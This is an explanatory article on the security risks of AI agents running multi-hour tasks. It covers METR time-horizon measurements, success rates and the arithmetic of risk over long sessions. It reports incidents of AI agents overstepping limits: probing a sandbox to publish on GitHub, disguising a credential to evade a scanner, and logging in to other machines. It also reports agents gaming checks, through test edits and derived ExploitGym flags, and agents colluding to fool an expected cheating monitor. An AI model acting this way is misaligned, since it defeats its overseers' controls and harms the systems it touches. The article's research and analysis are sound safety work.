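# Security risks of AI systems that carry out multi-hour tasks in cybersecurity, infrastructure updates and model training

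## What is a four-hour task, and can today's systems complete one?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a code repository, and chooses its own next action until it judges its task done. Companies now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person half a day or longer. The agent often holds passwords, can change files and can reach other computers, and nobody watches each step. The security risks of these jobs are the ways they can harm the systems the agent works on, the people who depend on those systems, or other AI models the agent helps to build.

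Much of the risk lies in three fields. In cybersecurity, an agent may receive a report of a flaw in a program, find the faulty lines, write a fix and test it. In infrastructure, it may update the software of a water company or a power grid, including operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches). Careful operators use a staged rollout, updating a few machines first and more only after a waiting period without faults. In model training, an agent may start and supervise the training run of another AI model, saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which training can resume. The training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well.

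An agent can cause harm in any of these fields because it is misaligned, compromised or maliciously deployed. A misaligned agent pursues a goal, or uses means, that the people in charge did not intend and would not approve. For example, an agent told to stop a server from raising alarms might switch off the alarm without fixing the fault. A compromised agent is under the influence of an outsider, who may use planted text, altered software, stolen credentials or tampered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). An agent updating pump software might open an online manual in which an outsider has hidden the sentence "send the passwords to this address", and obey it. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If the outsider had tampered with the update itself, it would be a supply-chain attack,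 which reaches its victims through software they trust. A maliciously deployed agent does what its operator wants, but the operator intends harm, as when an extortionist uses an agent to look for a way into a hospital's network.

The owner of a task can limit an agent by defining its scope, meaning the systems and actions the owner authorises. The owner can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems, and set approval points, where it must stop until a person agrees.

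How urgent these risks are depends partly on whether agents can complete four-hour tasks, and the best agents can complete many of them. A leading model from early 2026 would be expected to complete about 75% of four-hour tasks on a well-organized test suite. In daily work at OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, the figure for October 2026 is closer to 40%.

### Human time and running time

A four-hour task is one that would take a skilled person four hours. Running time is how long the agent itself works, which can be far shorter or far longer. Figures for both usually come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff and is funded mainly by private philanthropy. It accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the AI companies whose models it helps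 to test.

When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They take fewer actions, look up less and often write in one attempt what would take a programmer several. An agent may therefore finish a four-hour task in an hour, or in twenty minutes. METR gives no exact running times because they vary with the company that hosts the model and the software around it.

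Agents can also work for days. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents six days of wall-clock time and thousands of dollars of credit to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use and dropped its most ambitious aims within the first day. A session (one agent's continuous work on one task, from instruction to final report) can therefore be very long even if the agent achieves nothing very hard.

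Reporters can easily confuse the time a task takes a human with the time it takes an agent. Fortune (2026) wrote in September of successful tasks at OpenAI "that took agents between four and eight hours". OpenAI had sorted those tasks by how long a human would need, and the agents may have finished them in less time.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical multi-hour task is repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

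### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes and that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

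METR arrives at such a number in three steps. First, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It gives them the same instructions and generally the same tools as the agents, and asks them to be quick. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Then it has the agent try each task, currently six times. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which the agent gets its score by a trick without doing the work.

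In the last step, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The resulting S-shaped curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Because the regression uses the logarithm, doubling a task's length from one hour to two counts as much as doubling it from four to eight. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

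Any two points fix such a curve, which makes it easy to work out the success rate at four hours. It helps to think in odds, successes per failure. At the 50% horizon, H50, the odds are 1; at the 80% horizon, H80, they are 4. For a task of length t the curve gives

odds of success = (H50 / t)^k, where k = log 4 / log(H50 / H80).

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads its 80% horizon off the chart as 4 hours, but a value of about 3 hours 6 minutes is also in use. With horizons of 16 and 3.1 hours, k is 0.845. A four-hour task is a quarter of 16 hours, so the odds of success are 4 to the power 0.845, or 3.2 to 1, which is a 76% chance. If the 80% horizon is 4 hours, the chance is 80% by definition.

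METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had, so the true 50% horizon of Mythos Preview could be much longer. But doubling it to 32 hours, with the 80% horizon unchanged, raises the estimated success rate on four-hour tasks only from 76% to 77%.

A 76% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks, and running the agent again will not help with those.

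The underlying estimates are only roughly reliable for single models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit. The human completion times are also uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Mythos Preview, a shift of that size would put the success rate on four-hour tasks anywhere between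 61% and 87%. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

There is also some doubt about whether task length tracks difficulty evenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve where METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range the relationship was almost linear. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is mildly reassuring about the method for four-hour tasks, since they fall in the range where length does track difficulty.

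In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart built on it leaves out reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of current AI. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. It adds that the 80% trend is much like the 50% trend and expects the same at higher levels, though it has not measured them. For security work, Marcus has the stronger argument. An operator who gives an agent access to a power company's control software wants to know about failures as rare as one in a hundred, and nobody has measured those for four-hour tasks.

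In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are contrived. He draws partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Security work combines most of the features that these tasks lack, above all penalties for mistakes.

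METR has since tried to address some of this. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

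*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, describes the report's main result, which was that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish was found to be doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also relays two of the report's reservations, that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates and that few of its tasks require judgment. If these results hold, a four-hour task with a checkable answer is now ordinary for the best models. The working-week figure is less reliable than the older figures, for which METR mostly timed people doing the tasks.

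### Success in daily work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, adds evidence from inside an AI company to that from test suites. It reports how often the company's agents succeed at tasks set by its own researchers. An AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

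OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These averages cover kinds of work with very different rates, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

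Four hours is where the two bands meet, so the success rate for a task of exactly that length should lie between them. If one places each rate at the middle of its band and draws METR's kind of curve through the two points, the comparison looks like this:

| | 80% success at | 50% success at | Success at four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks | 3 h 6 min | 16 h or more | 76% |
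| Agents in OpenAI's own work, March 2026 | about 13 min | about 50 min | 17% |
| Agents in OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | about 16 min | about 2 h 15 min | 40% |

The OpenAI rows are rough estimates. A curve of this kind always fits two points exactly, and the values in the 80% column are far below the bands the data came from. The four-hour column is more reliable because it only interpolates between two published rates.

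Ramez Naam, an author and investor, has emphasised this gap the most. He fits the companies' data more fully and puts the 80% level at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with its model Gemini Argon. The OpenAI adjustment favours the agents by allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam argues that forecasts extending METR's trend are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He also finds that the 80% level at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict.

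The messiness of real work could explain part of that gap. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. In a workplace, as Lee observes, tasks depend on one another, goals shift while people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. In METR's own research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. A security fix that passes its tests may therefore still be unacceptable to maintainers.

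The length of a task also depends heavily on who is timed. METR times professionals who are new to the task. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its figures probably overstate the time an expert needs. Naam accepts that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. At that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 24 minutes could count as a four-hour task at METR.

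This correction can explain more of the gap than Naam grants. Multiplying the October figures in the table by ten gives about 22 hours at the 50% level and about 2 hours 40 minutes at the 80% level, both close to METR's figures for Mythos Preview. Naam's factors of 33 and 41 compare the companies' data with horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which METR did not measure. Those horizons come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on a general capability index into a time horizon. At the 80% level, METR's three to four hours for Mythos Preview is 12 to 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and a tenfold difference in timing would account for most of that gap.

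Naam has a good reply to this. Ten is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI's September report refers only to the "estimated time a human would take to complete the task", without specifying how well that human knows the code. Mythos Preview also dates from early 2026, and agents in October should have been ahead of it. So some of the gap is probably real, and messiness is the most likely cause. OpenAI does not dispute the direction of the gap. According to Faisal, the company says its models do less well on employees' tasks than on the easier, checkable ones in METR's original suite.

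The two sides disagree about the pace of improvement partly because they look at different success rates. By the rough curves above, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time rose from 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time barely moved, from 13 minutes to 16, so the agents are still not dependable on short tasks.

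OpenAI warns that its success rates depend on what staff choose to delegate as well as on the models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the tasks at which agents fail.

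For a security assessment, the lower figures are more useful for judging quality, and they are not reassuring. A 40% success rate at four hours means that most unaided attempts go wrong somewhere, on systems the agent can access. Some failures are hard to see. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions work that looked finished but still needed substantial correction by people. A malicious user can often fail several times and try again, so the 50% horizon is closer to the relevant number for them. Both sets of figures come from general software and research work. The discussion of malicious operators covers tests of attack skills.

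### How much long work people delegate

OpenAI also provides the closest available data on how often people give agents multi-hour tasks, though the data measure how long agents run. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent-workday. In mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. According to iXBT's summary of the November report, the daily figure per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays, the latter equal to about 46 hours of agent work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen.

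None of this shows what share of tasks would take a person four hours. An agent-workday could contain a dozen four-hour tasks finished quickly, one failed attempt at a small task, or hours of waiting for a training run. Based on internal data and staff impressions, the September report says that longer and higher-level tasks were becoming more common among those researchers delegated. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

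These are also the habits of people who build AI for a living, whose median use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Use at a water company or a hospital will look quite different. The numbers do show that long and parallel sessions have become normal at one company, and that a researcher there would need nearly two days to follow every step the agents took in one day.

### Is four hours a natural line?

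Nothing in the measurements changes abruptly at four hours. On the curve for Mythos Preview, success falls smoothly from 85% at two hours to 76% at four and 64% at eight. Fithian found only one bend in the relation between task length and difficulty, and it ends at about 30 minutes. A boundary between OpenAI's bands happens to fall at four hours because each band is twice as wide as the one before.

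The four-hour figure has a history in company policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, used the ability to carry out a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a warning level. Four hours is the middle of that range, counting in doublings (two, four, eight). The warning level was meant to give notice well before a model could do research by itself.

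Debate over the policy has since moved from task length to the overall pace of AI progress. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the study and the policy's wording that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" already appeared to have been crossed. Such a threshold can capture effects that no single task would reveal, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic, for example, had some of the study's key findings redacted. Task length is a cruder measure, but anyone with a set of timed tasks can apply it.

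Four hours is best treated as a convenient marker. It is well within the range of task lengths for which METR timed people, and on the boundary between two time bands for which OpenAI publishes results from real work, so both kinds of evidence apply. It is also about the length at which a job stops being a single action that someone can check at a glance. The agent has to find things out, try approaches, remember what failed and change its plan, mostly before anyone sees a result.

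## Why does a longer task carry more security risk?

A longer task usually means more actions, and each action is a chance for something to go wrong. The agent also has more time to get around obstacles, its instructions are further back in its context, it may have gained more passwords along the way, and hours may pass before a person looks at its work.

### The arithmetic of many actions

Suppose each action has the same small probability q of being harmful, whatever happened before it. The agent gets through one action without harm with probability 1 − q, and through n actions with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one harmful step is therefore

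1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 1 in 10,000, a session of 100 actions has about a 1% chance of harm and a session of 2,000 actions has about 18%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of actions at first, then more slowly, and reaches 50% after about 6,900 actions.

Most actions, such as reading a file or running a test in a sandbox, cannot do much harm. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "safety-critical opportunities", the moments at which an agent could break a safety rule. The paper also shows that the formula does not require actions to be independent. If the chance of a violation at every opportunity is at least ε, given everything the agent has done so far, then each opportunity multiplies the probability of no violation so far by at most 1 − ε. After n opportunities, the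 chance of at least one violation is therefore at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

The proof holds only if that minimum chance persists. If the risk were 1% at the first opportunity and halved at each later one, the total risk would stay below 2%, however long the session.

An average value of q cannot replace a minimum. If 99 sessions in 100 are perfectly safe and every action in the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of harm, the average is still 1 in 10,000. But 0.6% of 100-action sessions then include a harmful step, compared with 1% of 2,000-action sessions, so a session twenty times as long is less than twice as likely to go wrong. The total number of harmful steps is the same as before, but they all occur in the one bad session, which would contain about 20 of them if it ran to 2,000 actions.

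Experiments suggest that risk is concentrated in this way. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) put five models through 1,200 simulated sessions of ordinary office and technical work. They varied whether the agent was under time pressure, whether it could still see the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was possible. No violations occurred when no forbidden action was available, and violations were rare when the agent could see its limits. When it could no longer see them and a forbidden action was available, the violation rate reached 55%. A constant q therefore describes any single session poorly, and the risk of a longer task depends heavily on whether dangerous conditions become more likely as the session goes on.

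### Failing a task is different from doing harm

A similar formula may describe how agents fail at tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% time horizon as its half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

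The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found it to be four to six times shorter, which suggests that success falls off earlier than a half-life implies and more slowly afterwards. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a correction by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a curve of the form

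success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k),

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the chance of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. He found values around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves cannot show that the failure rate falls during a task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so even if each task had its own constant failure rate, the average over all tasks would still appear to fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao tries to separate the two explanations by checking how often an agent that succeeds at a task once also succeeds on a second attempt. Strong agreement between attempts means that much of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks.

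Zhao found no evidence in METR's public data that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For the five leading models in the older data, failure seemed to become more likely, but in the newer data this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, so it remains unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task.

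Even a settled answer would apply to failure, not harm. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck has failed safely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can also succeed "while taking unnecessary risks along the way", and ordinary success scores will not reflect those risks. Improvement can even reduce failures while increasing harm, because a session that used to end at the first serious obstacle now continues, which gives the agent a better chance of finishing and more opportunities to do damage.

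### Persistence after a block

The best documented example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company had given some staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) towards the end of training.

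OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up on the public submission when the sandbox stopped them.

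The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but they do not explain why it treated the sandbox as an obstacle. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did little damage because it revealed a training trick, but OpenAI could not undo it. A leaked password or customer file would have been just as hard to recall.

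A barrier gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose, again for illustration, that each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts then has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may learn from each one or keep repeating a hopeless idea. Still, a sandbox that was adequate for earlier models may have been so mainly because they stopped trying.

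OpenAI's account shows that a model can behave this way in ordinary research work, without an attacker or a malicious user. It covers only selected incidents and gives no rate per session, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole session.

### Instructions lost along the way

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and that training them to address this kept them aligned for longer. It published no figures, but several research groups have measured the effect.

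A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software around the agent usually has the model summarise the work so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. Researchers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent loses access to it unless the rule is also recorded somewhere the agent will look.

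*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed agents that had up to six hours to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary of an agent's work omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the prompt for each summary asked the model to keep constraints. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so nothing restores a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

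The same researchers examined 44 real programming sessions in which people gave agents 269 instructions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building from its own files, but an instruction such as "Don't touch the billing system" may exist only in the conversation.

Telling a model to keep safety rules when it summarises does not seem to prevent their loss. In an experiment in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), a model was given this instruction, but only 53% of the rules remained after the first summary and 10% after the fifth.

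*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models break a rule after losing it, using seven models and rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was in full view. After one summary, the violation rate was 30%, but it stayed at zero when the summary kept the rule. The increase was 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but only 6 for general norms such as protecting personal data, which models tend to respect without being told. An infrastructure operator's rules are often specific to the organisation. For example, a model cannot guess that a certain pump must stay on until the night shift arrives.

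Chen set tight limits on the length of summaries, which made them more likely to omit a rule. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the fixed system instructions, which compaction does not change. In tests by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first summary, so rules lost in a summary cannot have started it.

Agents can also overlook a rule that is still in the conversation. Shen and colleagues gave agents a task with a safety rule, followed it with a long, harmless conversation and then asked them to resume the task. After the long conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of cases when the request repeated the rule and in 12.4% when it did not. After a short conversation, repeating the rule made no difference. The long conversations held only about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), whereas a session of several hours can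 produce hundreds of thousands.

The 12.4% comes from scenarios designed around a rule that the agent could break, and such opportunities will be less common in ordinary work. But it is over a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 used above. If the cases were independent, an agent that resumed five such tasks would have a nearly even chance of breaking at least one rule.

### Single actions and whole sessions

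Many controls check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions, refer sensitive ones to a person and let the rest through. In another incident OpenAI described, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that this was to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

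An agent can expose sensitive information without evading any controls. Suppose an agent at a water company copies a network diagram into a shared folder to work on it. Two hours later, it gives an outside contractor access to the folder because the contractor needs a manual stored there. Both steps are permitted, but together they give the contractor access to the diagram. In a longer session, each new step can combine with more earlier steps in this way.

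Reviewing whole sessions can catch such combinations, but the reviewer, whether a person or another model, has to judge what the agent is working towards, and skilled work often looks odd from outside. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which proposes a monitor of this kind, warns that an overcautious one could interrupt legitimate expert work. OpenAI says that the first version of its own safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. Timing is also a difficulty, because evidence about a sequence builds up as the steps take effect, whereas a check on a single action can stop that action before it happens.

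The two approaches are more similar than they seem if the check on single actions also uses information from earlier in the task. Shen and colleagues tested a filter that judged each proposed action against the rules and approvals recorded earlier. On a small model, it reduced the failures they were studying from 27.8% of cases to 1.7%. A filter like this can cover any harm that someone has foreseen and written a rule about. It is harder to write a rule against what OpenAI's model did when it spent an hour probing its sandbox, because each attempt could pass for ordinary troubleshooting. Someone reviewing the whole hour would probably have understood what was happening.

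### What builds up during a session

An agent tends to gain access as it works. It may start with one password, find others in configuration files, receive temporary permissions and leave connections open. When OpenAI later replayed some of the model's earlier work with new safeguards, the model detected that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines under its owner's account. It also tried and failed to access machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI judged this behavior low severity and found no good reason for it.

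If an agent gains access to more systems as it works, a late mistake can do more damage than an early one. Suppose each action is equally likely to cause harm, and the damage is proportional to the number of systems the agent can reach. If that number grows by the same amount with each action, a session of 2,000 actions has about 400 times the expected damage of a session of 100, although it has only 20 times as many actions. An operator can avoid this growth by withdrawing each permission after use.

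Mistakes also build on each other. If an agent wrongly concludes in its first ten minutes that a live server is a spare, it may spend the next three hours making changes to it that would be sensible on a spare. The harm appears late and is hard to trace to the original mistake.

Some models also make more mistakes after they have already made some. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They scored each step separately, so a wrong total did not count against later steps. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps. The effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that reason before answering, so it is less of a concern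 for current agents. However, an agent that reasons well from a false premise will still get the wrong result.

Harmful actions can continue for longer when nobody is watching. If nobody inspects a six-hour session until it ends, a harmful step at a random moment goes unnoticed for three hours on average. During that time, the agent may install a bad update on more machines, or outsiders may copy what it has published. Reviewers at a company like OpenAI can't eliminate this delay by reading faster, because agents there do more in a day than one person could follow.

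### Would many short tasks be any safer?

Length alone may not increase the risk, because a company that splits its work into short tasks still has to do all of it. If every action carries the same risk and every session has the same access, twenty sessions of 100 actions together have the same 18% chance of at least one harmful step as a single session of 2,000, and banning long sessions would not reduce that chance.

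Short tasks might even carry more risk than long ones. If the chance of failure falls as a task goes on, each fresh agent starts again at the high initial rate, as the forum post *on economics of a s i agents* points out. It is unknown whether the chance of harm falls in the same way, and Zhao's results cast doubt on whether even the chance of failure does.

In practice the conditions rarely hold, partly because people review work more often when it is split into short tasks. In the bad case described earlier, something about the setting, perhaps a misconfigured permission, gives every action a 1 in 100 chance of harm. An unsupervised session of 2,000 actions would then produce about 20 harmful actions on average. If a person checks after every 100 actions, notices any harm and stops the work, the average falls to about 1.6. Review loses this benefit if the reviewer approves results without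 looking, or sees only a final report that omits the steps the agent took.

A new session can also start with the rules restated and only the permissions needed for its part of the job. In Shen's tests, GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions was 1.0% with the rule repeated and 12.4% without, which suggests how much restating the rules could help. But short sessions that share accounts, files and notes carry over much of the old state, and a handover note can omit a rule just as a summary can.

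Some long jobs, such as the multi-hour repairs in METR's tests, cannot be split into shorter ones, and an agent is likely to meet more obstacles during them. Time pressure alone caused few violations in the experiments by Ying and colleagues, which is some evidence that hard goals don't push agents to break rules. However, their agents always had a permitted way to finish the task. OpenAI's model had no permitted way to publish on GitHub and spent an hour finding a way around the restriction.

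## What happens when the system pursues its goal in ways nobody authorised?

The OpenAI model that spent an hour getting around its sandbox did so to publish a research result. Its goal was ordinary, but nobody had authorised its methods. Misalignment can also take other forms, which call for different precautions.

An agent may complete its task by forbidden means, such as using an engineer's password without permission to restore a database. It may get a good score without doing the task properly, as when a programming agent edits a test so that its faulty code passes. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, such as staying in operation or gaining influence over later models, whatever task it is given. This last kind of agent would be the hardest to deal with, because it would have a reason to behave well whenever it expected someone to check.

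The incidents of 2026 clearly show agents using forbidden methods and gaming scores, often in the same session. There is little evidence of agents having goals of their own. The closest example comes from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, in which some agents gave up their own tasks to help other agents.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach began while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical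 report of August 2026, most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part.

Many of the tasks in OpenAI's tests may have had no solution, because a flaw in a program does not always give an attacker enough control to reach the secret data. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

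All the agents could install software from the same internal package store. Agents had used the store to leave each other notes during earlier training runs, and in late June some had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy and resumed its tests on 7 July.

The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because its target program discarded the output that the attack depended on. It had noticed other agents using the store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands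 of agents that OpenAI had launched were using this message board, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right answer for every task without attacking anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by a Redwood researcher, says that this happened "within 4 hours" but gives no starting point. The full report says "within hours". One agent suggested the method within an hour of the board's first message, and another later checked it against a real flag, so four hours is plausible if measured from the start of the board. But the first of the agents that used the board had started work about 26 hours before it existed. The four hours are also running time for a group of agents working in parallel, so they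 don't show how long a person would have taken to discover the method.

According to METR, an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second model to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

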